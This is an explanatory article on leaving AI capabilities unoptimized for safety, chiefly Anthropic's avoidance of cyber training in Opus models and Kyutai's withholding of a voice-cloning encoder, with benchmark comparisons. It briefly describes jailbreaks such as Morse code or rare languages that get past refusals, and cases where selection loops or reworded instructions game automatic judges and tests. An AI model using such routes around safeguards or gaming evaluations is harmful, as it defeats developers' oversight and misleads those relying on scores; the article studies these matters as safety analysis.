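# Leaving an AI capability unoptimized on purpose, as a safety choice

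## What does it mean to leave a capability unoptimized?

Leaving an AI capability unoptimized means choosing not to improve a skill that the developer could measure and improve, usually because a more skilled model would also be more useful to criminals. A recent example is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), the document of test results and safety findings that Anthropic publishes with each Claude model, calls it "a general purpose model that is not optimized for cyber capability".

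In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic wrote that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks. This describes the training, not how well the model can attack a computer. Opus 5 turned out better at such work than its predecessor, and in the same passage Anthropic says the model's cyber skill likely comes from general improvement. A company that "did not deliberately train" a model on these tasks may simply never have considered doing so. *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the launch announcement, makes clear that Anthropic chose not to, stating that the company "intentionally avoided" such training, as it had with the earlier Opus 4.8.

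Under either wording, Opus 5 may well have been trained on a lot of text about hacking. Anthropic used public text from the internet, and it mentions deduplication and classification among its cleaning methods but not the removal of security material. The company also did not hold back on programming, where the model made some of its largest gains, and code that exploits software flaws is one kind of program. The statement applies only to this model, not to everything Anthropic builds. Anthropic used nearly the same words about Claude Sonnet 5, yet it has since released Claude Mythos 5.1, which it ranks with its sibling Fable 5.1 as the strongest at cyber tasks of any model it has released.

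### How a capability gets into a model

A capability metric is a score for how well a model does one kind of task. For hacking, it might be the share of known software flaws for which the model writes a working attack. For a voice generator, it might be speaker similarity, which measures how closely generated speech matches the voice in a reference recording.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two stages in which models acquire most of their capabilities. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections (the "weights" or "parameters") whenever it makes a mistake. Developers don't plan what the model learns subject by subject, so a model that has processed virology papers will know some virology. Post-training then refines the model through methods that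 include fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. In mathematics and coding, a computer can often assign the reward automatically by checking the answer or running the program's tests. The same is true of much of hacking, where software can check whether an attack worked, so a developer with a good test of cyber capabilities already has most of what it needs to train a model on them.

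Optimization pressure is anything in development that pushes a metric up. A developer can apply it in three ways: choosing data rich in the subject, rewarding success at the task, or making several versions of a model and keeping the one with the best score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations go wrong, gives a similar list and adds the incentive that public leaderboards create. It warns against treating these as equivalent, because picking a saved version is much blunter than training on a reward.

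Pressure can also act on the software around the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which revised written instructions raised an automatic judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without changing the weights. The new instructions had only adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and the system was no more precise at finding defects than before. Testers use similar methods to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. It can be as simple as a message telling a model that has given up to keep trying.

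An unoptimized capability is one to which the developer deliberately applies no optimization pressure. It may still improve because the model as a whole improves, an effect called spillover.

### Raising a score without training on it

Of the ways to optimize a capability, selection is the easiest to overlook. In an invented example, a developer finishes ten versions of a model that differ in small details of post-training, none of them trained on cyber tasks. Their true success rates on cyber problems average 40%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The developer tests each version on a fresh set of 600 problems and selects the one with the highest score. Luck alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 2 points (the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 600 is 0.02). Combined with the real differences, it gives the ten scores a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8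 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected version should score about 44.4%. Because luck accounts for half the variance, it also accounts for about half of that version's lead, and the version would solve about 42.2% of new problems.

The developer releases the winning version and can truthfully say it never trained on cyber tasks, but that version is about two points better at them than the average one.

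The real part of the gain may be smaller than that. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) compared checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training. Across 75 small fine-tuning runs, the best and worst checkpoints of a run differed by a median of 3.5 points. But when the researchers chose a checkpoint by its accuracy on roughly 300 mathematics questions and tested it on different questions, it beat the last checkpoint by only 0.01 points, with a confidence interval from −0.33 to +0.35. On that evidence, choosing among checkpoints of a single run might yield almost no gain.

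Developers have more to choose from when they make the versions of a model differently. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues entered models in Chatbot Arena, which publicly ranks models by users' votes. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, a difference that can only be luck. Two different variants of another scored 1059 and 1097, though with margins of error of some 20 to 30 points. They also found that Meta had tried 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4, and they say that developers very commonly choose among several final candidates. The more alike the candidates are, the less such a search can inflate the score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries in the scenarios they consider.

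Selection can favor exploiting a test even when nobody intends it to. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), a language model proposed programs for graphics chips, and a simple loop kept each one that beat the previous best score. That rule was enough to produce programs that exploited the test. Unlike training, selection is limited to skills that at least one candidate already has.

The hypothetical developer could instead choose its release by a coding test and never run the cyber test. If coding and cyber skill correlate at 0.8 across the ten versions, and the coding scores have the same spread and noise as the cyber scores, the winner would still be about 1.7 points better at cyber than the average version. That gain is spillover, because the cyber score played no part in the decision. A developer that wants to leave a capability unoptimized should therefore keep that capability's metric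 out of both training and the choice of release, though it can still measure the capability. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training to see whether any crosses a danger threshold, and a test used only as an alarm does not raise the capability. A promise that covers only training tasks does not cover how a company chooses which version to release.

### Six kinds of restraint

Companies tend to use the same few words, especially "safeguards", for very different measures. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) sorts the measures for openly released models into those that prevent a capability, those that remove it afterwards and those that constrain access to it. Six categories are more useful here, ordered roughly from the start of a model's development to its use by the public.

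**Not training toward the capability.** This is the choice in the strict sense, and the rest of the discussion compares the others with it. The developer applies no pressure by any of the three routes, but also removes nothing. The model keeps whatever it picks up from general data and from spillover, which may be nothing or a great deal.

In **data filtering**, the developer removes material on a subject from the training data before the model learns from it. The forget domain is the subject in which the filter is meant to weaken the model, and the retain domain is everything the filter is meant to leave intact. In the study by Maiwald and colleagues, the forget domain was viral proteins and the retain domain was all other proteins. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text in two steps. A keyword list flagged suspect documents with little compute, and a small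 language model then identified which of them really concerned dangerous biology. Filtering goes further than abstention because it changes the pretraining data. It also makes mistakes, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* it seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

A developer can also **actively reduce a capability** by training a model to be worse at it, which is usually called unlearning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that current methods can be fragile and can damage other skills. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. That goes beyond what the company reported for Opus 5, although the statement does not show whether the efforts worked.

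**Withholding a component.** A developer can sometimes leave out the part of a model that contains a skill. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that concentrates the knowledge behind a dangerous capability in a small subset of the parameters, which the developer can remove before release. The developer then has two models and might give trusted users the complete one. Strictly speaking, withholding is a way of restricting access, since the developer still has the capability, but it belongs in a separate category because the public model lacks that capability.

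**Refusal training** teaches the model to decline requests that it may still be able to fulfil. It does not remove the skill, so a jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to get around the safeguards, can bring it out again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes methods as simple as putting the request in Morse code or in a language that is rare in the training data. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of Opus 5 without safeguards and uses it to test what the model could do if it did not refuse.

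**Access restriction** limits who may use an existing capability, by vetting users, blocking requests or withholding a component. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the clearest case. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), they share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the one for general use, sends certain requests about cyber, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic also blocks some requests to Opus 5. It screens all Opus 5 traffic with a probe that reads the model's internal activity, and a second model judges the exchanges that look suspicious. Anthropic lifts some of the blocks for security professionals who join its Cyber Verification Program.

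Refusal training and access restriction only block a capability. Filtering, active reduction and withholding a component aim to remove it from the model the public gets, with varying success. Unlearning is the doubtful one of these methods, because a skill that no longer shows up in tests may only be hidden. Not training toward a capability doesn't guarantee that it will be absent or blocked, which is presumably why Anthropic did not rely on that alone.

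### The case for and against

The main argument for leaving a skill out is that a jailbreak cannot draw out a skill the model lacks, so developers do not have to guard against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers who rely on refusals need examples of each failure to train against it, while attackers keep finding new ones. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs also have weaknesses that attackers can exploit, and they take extra computing power for as long as the model is in service.

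The argument is stronger for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch off any filter around it, and the developer cannot recall the copies, so the only protection left is what the parameters do or do not contain. The relevant measure is tamper resistance, meaning how much money, computing, data and skill it takes to undo a safeguard by altering the model. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that knowledge a model never learned will be much harder to draw out than knowledge it has learned to conceal, and their fine-tuning experiments support this up to a point. They also found that a model without the dangerous knowledge could still use it when somebody supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

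But the same skill is also useful to other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in cybersecurity and biosecurity, capabilities that help defenders may also speed up attackers. A defender looks for the same flaw in the same code as an intruder. For people with disabilities, the overlap can be complete. Someone who is losing their speech to illness may want a synthetic voice that sounds like their own, which requires high speaker similarity. A blind person may want to know who has just walked into the room. In both cases the same score measures the danger and the benefit, so a developer cannot limit the danger while increasing the benefit.

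Blocks also hurt legitimate users. When Fable 5 came out, a manager at Anthropic told Axios the company was being "deliberately more conservative", which meant some honest scientific and security work would go to the weaker model. But a developer can loosen a block later, or lift it for one person. Anthropic expected the cyber filters on Opus 5 to trigger about 85% less often than those on Fable 5, and it let the new model look for flaws in source code, which its coding customers wanted. A hospital's security team can apply for an exemption from a filter, but an exemption won't help if the model lacks the skill, unless the developer has kept a second, complete model for such users.

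Leaving a skill out seems better when the model's weights will be public and few honest users need the skill, while blocking it seems better when the developer keeps control of the model and many honest users need it. Both sides of the argument assume that a capability nobody trains will be missing. If spillover supplies it anyway, leaving it untrained deprives defenders of little and gives little protection, so the developer has to rely on blocks. Anthropic gave Opus 5, which it had not optimized for cyber, safeguards much like those on Fable 5.

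## Does a capability stay low when nobody trains for it?

Anthropic's Claude Opus models offer the clearest public evidence on whether an untrained skill stays weak, because the company announced that it was not training their cyber skills and then published test results for those skills. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic went from trying to weaken these skills in one Opus model to not training them in the next two. Opus 5 still became almost as good as Claude Mythos 5, a much stronger cyber model, at finding software flaws, but it stayed well behind at turning those flaws into working attacks.

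### From reducing the skill to leaving it alone

In April 2026 Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Mythos Preview. The company did not release it to the public because it feared misuse, but gave large technology companies access for defensive work through Project Glasswing. According to the launch text reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company planned to test new cyber safeguards on less capable models first. The first of these was Opus 4.7, released on April 16. Anthropic had also experimented with reducing this model's cyber skill during training. In *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, the technology journalist Bathgate could not remember another developer deliberately weakening one of its leading models.

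The results are consistent with a modest effect. Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming on real software projects, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. Yet the blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, summarized the two models' cyber skills as similar. If better programming normally brings better hacking, something kept Opus 4.7's hacking from improving along with its programming.

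A comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gives weak evidence for the same conclusion. Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro by 64.3% to 57.7%, but scored lower, 48.6% to 52.4%, on the hardest cyber tasks of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports these cyber scores and notes that the 2.8-point gap between the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, was within the margin of error. The 3.8-point gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 could easily be noise too. A firm answer would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a second copy trained in the same way but without the reduction.

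Opus 4.8 followed on May 28, and Anthropic had only avoided cyber training for it. Without safeguards, it was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's cyber tests. The two models performed about the same with safeguards on, so ordinary users would not have seen the increase. Opus 4.8 remained substantially behind Mythos Preview, and at that point avoiding cyber training seemed to be working reasonably well.

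Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model that Anthropic also described as not optimized for cyber tasks, came out on June 30. Opus 5 followed on July 24 with a far larger increase.

### What the cyber tests measure

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could misuse, and an exploit is code that misuses it. A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at writing exploits for them, or the reverse. Anthropic ran several tests covering different parts of this work with its blocks switched off, so a low score reflects a lack of ability rather than a blocked response.

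OSS-Fuzz, a test Anthropic developed, measures both finding flaws and exploiting them. It uses about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model receives a fully patched program, with no hint about where a flaw might be, and has to find one and get as far as it can toward an exploit. Scores run from 0.2, for crashing the program through a memory error, to 1.0, for a complete exploit that takes control of what the program does next. Any score above zero therefore means that the model found a flaw.

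In the Firefox 147 test, Anthropic gives the model 50 groups of crashes that an older model, Opus 4.6, already found in a version of the browser. Mozilla has since fixed them all. The model has to work out which crashes are useful and build a working exploit from one of them. It gets five attempts at each group, 250 in total, and half marks for partial control. The target is the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, without the outer layers of protection of a real user's browser, so a full score does not show that the model can break into someone's computer.

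ExploitBench uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model sees both the vulnerable code and the fix, and can earn up to 16 points for progress toward full control. Several of V8's defenses stay on. Telling Opus 5 to keep trying whenever it gave up early raised its average score only from 9.62 to 10.14. Anthropic did not build special software around the model to raise its scores, so a determined attacker might get more out of it.

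CyScenarioBench, by the security company Irregular, covers whole operations. The model works through a simulated company network. Each step depends on earlier ones, the simulated employees vary in how careful they are, and monitoring software reacts to what the model does. A model that makes a mistake has to detect it and recover. Irregular based the scenarios on real incidents and keeps them private so that developers can't train on them by accident. Anthropic ran nine of the scenarios.

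### How much of the gap Opus 5 closed

Opus 5 falls between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The share of the gap it closed is its gain over Opus 4.8 divided by Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8. For finding flaws on OSS-Fuzz, that share is (79.4 − 38.5) / (80 − 38.5), or about 99%.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
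| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147, attempts with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 on the early stages of an attack but did much worse on the later ones. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 got at least partial control in 218 attempts and turned 131 of them (60%) into full exploits. For Mythos 5 the figures were 225 and 221 (98%), and for Opus 4.8 they were 172 and 22 (13%).

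The percentages in the last column are less exact than they look. The 99% may partly reflect a ceiling, since both models stopped at about 80% of the targets and the rest may have been too hard for either. If so, the test could not show any difference between them. If the 250 attempts at full exploits in Firefox were independent, random variation alone would leave the true share anywhere between about 46% and 63%. The real range is wider because each group of crashes appears five times, so the attempts are not independent.

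The 41% is the weakest of these figures because it comes from only nine challenges. Fully solving one more is worth 11 points, which is more than Opus 5's 9.3-point lead over Opus 4.8.

The choice of scale makes little difference. A rise from 80% to 90% can be harder to achieve than one from 40% to 50%, so researchers often compare the logarithms of the odds of success instead. On that scale, the shares are 98% for finding flaws, 56% for Firefox exploits and 45% for CyScenarioBench.

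### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute also tested Opus 5 and found a smaller difference from Mythos 5 than Anthropic did. It had early versions of the model attack three simulated networks, with a limit of 100 million tokens (word-sized pieces of text) per attempt. It found that Opus 5 performed similarly overall to both Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reprinted this finding in full.

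One of these networks, which the institute calls "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps to take over. Bathgate reported that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Opus 5, a general model without cyber training, later succeeded in eight of ten.

"Doing Life" is a similar network with basic security measures added, such as antivirus software on every machine. Opus 5 got to step 22 of 23, one step further than any model before it. On average, though, it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, so its best attempt alone would overstate its ability relative to theirs.

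The remaining network, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system. Only a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved it, in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Opus 5 failed, but on average it got further than Mythos 5.

The institute's results probably differ from Anthropic's partly because the institute builds its networks with weaknesses that are common in real companies, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker has to find and combine these, which takes less exploit writing, the skill at which Opus 5 lags. This doesn't explain the CyScenarioBench result as well, because that benchmark also simulates attacks on whole networks and Opus 5 was well behind on it. The reason might be that CyScenarioBench's monitoring reacts to attacks, whereas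 the institute's networks only record what they detect. The gap might also be luck, since the benchmark has only nine challenges.

After reading both sets of results, thezvi (*Claude Opus 5*) did not think Opus 5 belonged in the same category as the Mythos models, but could see how the institute's tests had led it to conclude otherwise. The institute cautions that its test networks are small, no human defenders fight back, and the model starts with access and a clear objective. It concluded that Opus 5 can attack small, weakly secured company networks once inside them, about as well as the two Mythos models can. For that kind of attack, the institute detected no difference from the lack of cyber training.

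### Why general improvement carries over to hacking

Debugging a program and searching it for vulnerabilities involve nearly the same steps: reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does with unexpected input, running it, studying the failure, guessing at the cause and testing the guess. Many vulnerabilities are ordinary programming mistakes with security consequences, so a model that learns to find mistakes in general will find these too. A developer that rewards a model for solving programming problems therefore strengthens most of the skills needed to find vulnerabilities, even if none of the problems mentions security.

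Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that Opus 5, given a real bug in a popular package manager, found the underlying cause and fixed an unusual case that the community's own repair had missed. This is very close to vulnerability research. Anthropic also describes Opus 5 as much better at checking its work and trying again until it succeeds, which is useful in almost any long technical task. It is hard to see how the company could have withheld these abilities and still sold a good programming model. According to The Decoder, the AI Security Institute likewise sees the rise in models' attack skills as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy.

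The best evidence for spillover comes from comparing Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, which Anthropic released within two months of each other and says it did not deliberately train for cyber tasks. On ExploitBench they produced 2, 0 and 99 complete exploits respectively, and on CyScenarioBench they solved 24.4%, 3.3% and 33.7% of the challenges. If Anthropic's account is right, differences in deliberate cyber training can't easily explain such a spread.

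Long tasks can also make a moderate improvement look like a sudden jump. In a hypothetical 12-step exploit where any failure ruins the attempt, a model that gets each step right 82% of the time succeeds in about 9% of attempts (0.82¹²). At 95% per step, it succeeds 54% of the time, and at 99%, 89% of the time. These results are close to the Firefox scores of Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Real exploits do not consist of equal and independent steps, but the arithmetic shows how a model could go from almost never succeeding to succeeding half the time without learning anything specific to hacking.

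Spillover will be weaker for skills that share less with the work developers train for. Recognizing where someone took a photograph, for instance, has less in common with programming.

### What explains the remaining gap

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reported that Anthropic says it deliberately kept Opus 5 weak at exploitation by avoiding cyber training. That may be right, but the published results cannot confirm it, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in more than their cyber training.

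The most obvious other explanation for the gap is model size. thezvi accepted that the missing training explains part of it, but suspected that size matters too, because larger models seem to have a greater advantage on the most complex tasks than on everyday ones. Anthropic has not published the figures that would settle this. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Opus 5's parameter count, architecture and training methods as undisclosed, and *Behold Mythos!* does the same for Mythos 5. Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, costs twice as much per token as Opus 5. That would fit a larger model, although prices also depend on other factors. It is also unclear how much cyber training Mythos 5 received, so the comparison may not be between a trained model and an untrained one.

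For a proper test, a developer would train two models of the same size and design on the same data, then give one cyber tasks in post-training and the other an equal amount of unrelated work. Any difference in their cyber scores would come from the cyber training. This would be expensive at the scale of Opus 5, but a developer could do it with much smaller models. Without such a test, it helps to compare Opus 5 with Mythos 5 in areas where Anthropic announced no restraint.

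On Anthropic's automated biology tests, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. It was weaker on long, independent research tasks, where it spent time on unproductive checks and made its work more elaborate than necessary. This resembles the cyber results, where it also came close on short tasks and fell behind on long ones, even though Anthropic did not report holding back on biology training.

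The invented 12-step exploit shows how this could happen. If three models complete each step 82%, 95% and 99% of the time, the middle one closes 75% of the gap between the other two on a two-step task, 56% on a 12-step task and 29% on a 30-step task. A model that was slightly less reliable at everything would fall further behind as tasks got longer, with or without cyber training. Results on ExploitGym, a public test with 869 real vulnerabilities, are consistent with this. Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours for each exploit, but it fell behind when they had six.

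Opus 5's results varied widely across Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, which do not involve hacking. The published results do not include Opus 4.8, so the gaps here are between Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Opus 5 overtook Mythos 5 at speeding up low-level programs. It closed 94% of the gap on the easier version of a task about training language models and 71% on writing a compiler, but it did worse than Opus 4.7 at forecasting. Given this variation, closing 55% of a gap does not look unusual enough to require a special explanation.

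Other evidence suggests that avoiding cyber training did limit Opus 5's ability to write exploits. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, a demanding set of software tasks, and more than doubled Opus 4.8's score. Yet it writes working exploits much less often than Mythos 5 does, so it seems to lack something specific. Exploits require detailed knowledge of how programs arrange their memory and how to get around particular defenses, which ordinary programming rarely requires. Cyber training would be a natural way to acquire that knowledge. The most reasonable reading is that avoiding such training had almost no effect on finding flaws and some effect on exploiting them, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much.

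The size of the spillover is uncertain for two more reasons. Opus 4.8 may have inherited some of the earlier reduction if Anthropic built it on top of Opus 4.7. Its scores would then be artificially low, and part of the jump to Opus 5 would be a recovery from that. Anthropic also trained Opus 5 partly on text generated by other models, which it did not name. If they included a Mythos model, some of the jump could have come from that model's skill, passed on through ordinary programming examples, rather than from Opus 5 becoming more capable by itself.

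### After Opus 5

The remaining gap, whatever its cause, did not last. On September 22, 2026, two months after Opus 5, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and reported that it matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card. Mythos 5.1 had come out only three weeks earlier and was until then one of the company's two strongest models at cyber tasks.

It is unclear whether Anthropic was still avoiding cyber training by then. The opening summary of the Opus 5.5 system card has a paragraph on cyber tests but doesn't mention cyber training, although the summaries for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 did. The short model descriptions in Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) don't resolve this, because they use the same general wording about training data for nearly every model. Even the description of Opus 5's training doesn't mention cyber tasks.

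If Anthropic kept to its policy, general improvement was enough for a model without cyber training to match Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5's weakness at exploitation was only temporary. If Anthropic dropped the policy, it had held back for a few models over a few months. In July, thezvi had predicted that staying at the size of Opus and avoiding cyber training "won't work for long", though it could give defenders some time. Opus 5.5 was released about five months after Opus 4.7, whose cyber skill had been deliberately reduced.

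By September Anthropic was relying on safeguards that block requests. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the model has the safeguards developed for the company's most capable models, temporarily set to block more than Anthropic eventually intends. Anthropic soon did the same further down its range. In June, Sonnet 5 had been weak enough at hacking that Anthropic gave it safeguards like those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Its successor, Sonnet 5.5, was the first Sonnet model released with the cyber limits once reserved for the top models, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Constantin, 2026).

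It is unclear whether other laboratories have made a similar choice. Bathgate said the Opus 4.7 experiment seemed to be the first of its kind, but that remark was about actively reducing a capability. A company that simply left cyber tasks out of its training might never announce it. OpenAI shows no obvious sign of holding back. Its GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and the institute has also tested a version called GPT-5.5-Cyber. But a high score doesn't prove that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 for hacking, just as Opus 5's scores don't prove that Anthropic trained it for hacking.

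## How have developers limited the imitation and recognition of people?

Anthropic struggled to improve ordinary programming while holding back hacking because the two share so many skills. Voice copying is easier to separate from the rest of speech generation. Many speech generators take in the sound of a new speaker through a separate piece of software, the voice encoder, and several developers have published everything except that piece. Most of them, though, had already worked to make their voice copies accurate, and then limited who could make them.

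### How a model copies a voice

The best-documented case is Kyutai TTS, a text-to-speech model from Kyutai, a non-profit AI laboratory in Paris. *Streaming Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Delayed Streams Modeling* (Zeghidour, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. A program called a codec compresses recorded sound into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts, in frames of 80 milliseconds (12.5 per second). The model takes in text word by word and predicts the tokens of the matching speech, which the codec turns back into sound.

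The model gets the speaker's voice from the voice encoder, not from the text. The encoder is a neural network that converts ten seconds of someone's speech into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, which the main network uses as it generates speech. In training, the ten-second sample comes from the same speaker as the passage the model is learning to produce, but from outside that passage. The words in the sample are therefore little help, and the encoder learns to pick out what stays the same from one sentence to the next. According to Kyutai, the model matches the speaker's voice, intonation and mannerisms, and the quality of the recording.

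The trained encoder also works on people who were not in the training data. Anyone who has it can convert ten seconds of a stranger's speech into an embedding and have the model read any text in that voice. Without the encoder, users can work only with embeddings that someone else has computed.

Some models copy a voice without a separate voice encoder by treating the sample as the start of a recording and continuing it. Google's *AudioLM* (2022), an early example, generated seven seconds of speech from a three-second sample, and a speaker classifier recognized the same person in the continuation more than 92% of the time. Continuation can be unreliable. *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish system, skipped about half of every text when given samples of 20 seconds or more. Its developers switched to using the sample only to set the voice, and the clones stayed just as similar to the speakers. For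 a higher grade of clone, they fine-tune a small add-on to the model on one to five minutes of a person's speech.

### How to score the likeness

Developers compute speaker similarity with yet another network, usually one built for speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. It converts the real and the generated recording into embeddings *a* and *b*, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

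similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

If the embeddings had only two numbers each, say (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and embeddings at right angles score 0. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers.

The score depends heavily on the network that computes it. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), one model scored 0.944, 0.866 and 0.766 on the same test with three verification networks. In *CLEAR* (2025), the speech model F5-TTS scored 0.66 with one network and 0.958 with another. CLEAR's own speech model did well when people judged the likeness but trailed its competitors on the computed score. Its developers attributed this partly to biases in the network. A similarity of 75% is therefore comparable only with scores from the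 same network and the same recordings, and it doesn't mean that a clone fools three out of four listeners.

Developers can deliberately raise a model's speaker similarity score. *JoyVoice* (2025) reports that giving the model a speaker embedding raised similarity substantially but made its pronunciation less accurate. A developer that wanted to leave similarity unoptimized could omit the embedding and gain some accuracy. None of the companies discussed here describes omitting it for safety.

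### Kyutai's three releases

On July 3, 2025, Kyutai released Kyutai TTS for anyone to download but withheld the voice encoder. "To prevent abuse, we do not release the voice cloning capabilities directly," Kyutai wrote in the announcement. On the project page, it said this was to ensure that people's voices "are only cloned consensually".

Kyutai preferred to limit voice cloning to embeddings it had computed itself rather than rely on watermarks, which are inaudible marks that identify speech as synthetic. In the model card, the description that accompanies a published model, it argued that users of an open model can easily switch watermarking off. In its early experiments, passing the audio through its codec, Mimi, also removed the watermarks that existing speech systems use.

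Kyutai published a library of ready-made voices instead of the encoder. Some voices came from research recordings and others from volunteers. The volunteer project ran from June 2025 to February 2026, and Kyutai accepted 228 of 374 submissions after verification. Users could request voices outside the library but could not add them themselves.

Kyutai withheld a component rather than leaving similarity unoptimized. It measured the similarity score, advertised it, and announced the best result in French. It also published a comparison with other models alongside the release.

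| Model | Similarity, English | Similarity, French | Word errors, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSM | 82.5% | – | 5.47% |
| Kyutai TTS | 77.1% | 78.7% | 2.82% |
| Chatterbox | 70.3% | – | 5.47% |
| Dia | 69.7% | 61.1% | 4.16% |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | 57.4% | 63.8% | 3.1% |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 48.3% | 53.1% | 4.05% |
| Orpheus | 34.6% | – | 4.66% |

Kyutai also released a smaller, English-only model that could clone voices. It does this by continuation, so it needs only the codec, which Kyutai had published in September 2024. On the model card, Kyutai reports a similarity of 74.9% for this model and 80.9% for the main one. It calls the lower figure "in line with some of the existing baselines like CSM" and concludes that the model "seems safe to open source".

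The lower score does not seem to have been a safety measure in itself. Kyutai trained the small model on public datasets so that researchers could compare it fairly with other methods, and Kyutai doesn't mention trying to make the clones worse. It applied the metric after training, as a test for release.

That test is hard to reconcile with the July decision. In Kyutai's own table, CSM, an open model from Sesame, copied English voices better than the model whose encoder Kyutai was withholding. If matching CSM made the small model safe, then by the same reasoning the large one was safe too, at least in English. The 77.1% and the 80.9% for the main model come from different tests, so readers cannot simply add the small model's 74.9% to the table. The small model's card also gives neither CSM's score nor a threshold for counting as "in line".

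The third release was Kyutai's *Pocket TTS*, on January 13, 2026. It has only 100 million parameters, runs on an ordinary laptop at about six times the speed of speech, and can clone a voice from an audio file. Before downloading it, users must share their contact information and accept terms that prohibit, among other things, "voice impersonation or cloning without explicit and lawful consent". Kyutai also publishes a version without cloning, and *Pocket TTS 100M ONNX INT8* uses that version for a voice-assistant package.

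Six months earlier, in July 2025, Kyutai had tried to prevent abuse of voice cloning by withholding the encoder. With Pocket TTS, the safeguard against cloning a stranger's voice is the user's promise, which Kyutai cannot check once the model is running on someone else's machine. Neither the model card nor the documentation for Pocket TTS gives a reason for the change or repeats the comparison with CSM. Kyutai's list of projects built on Pocket TTS includes one that lets players talk to the characters of a video game in their original voices, but the list does not include whether the actors agreed.

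### Is a model safe if it is no worse than what exists?

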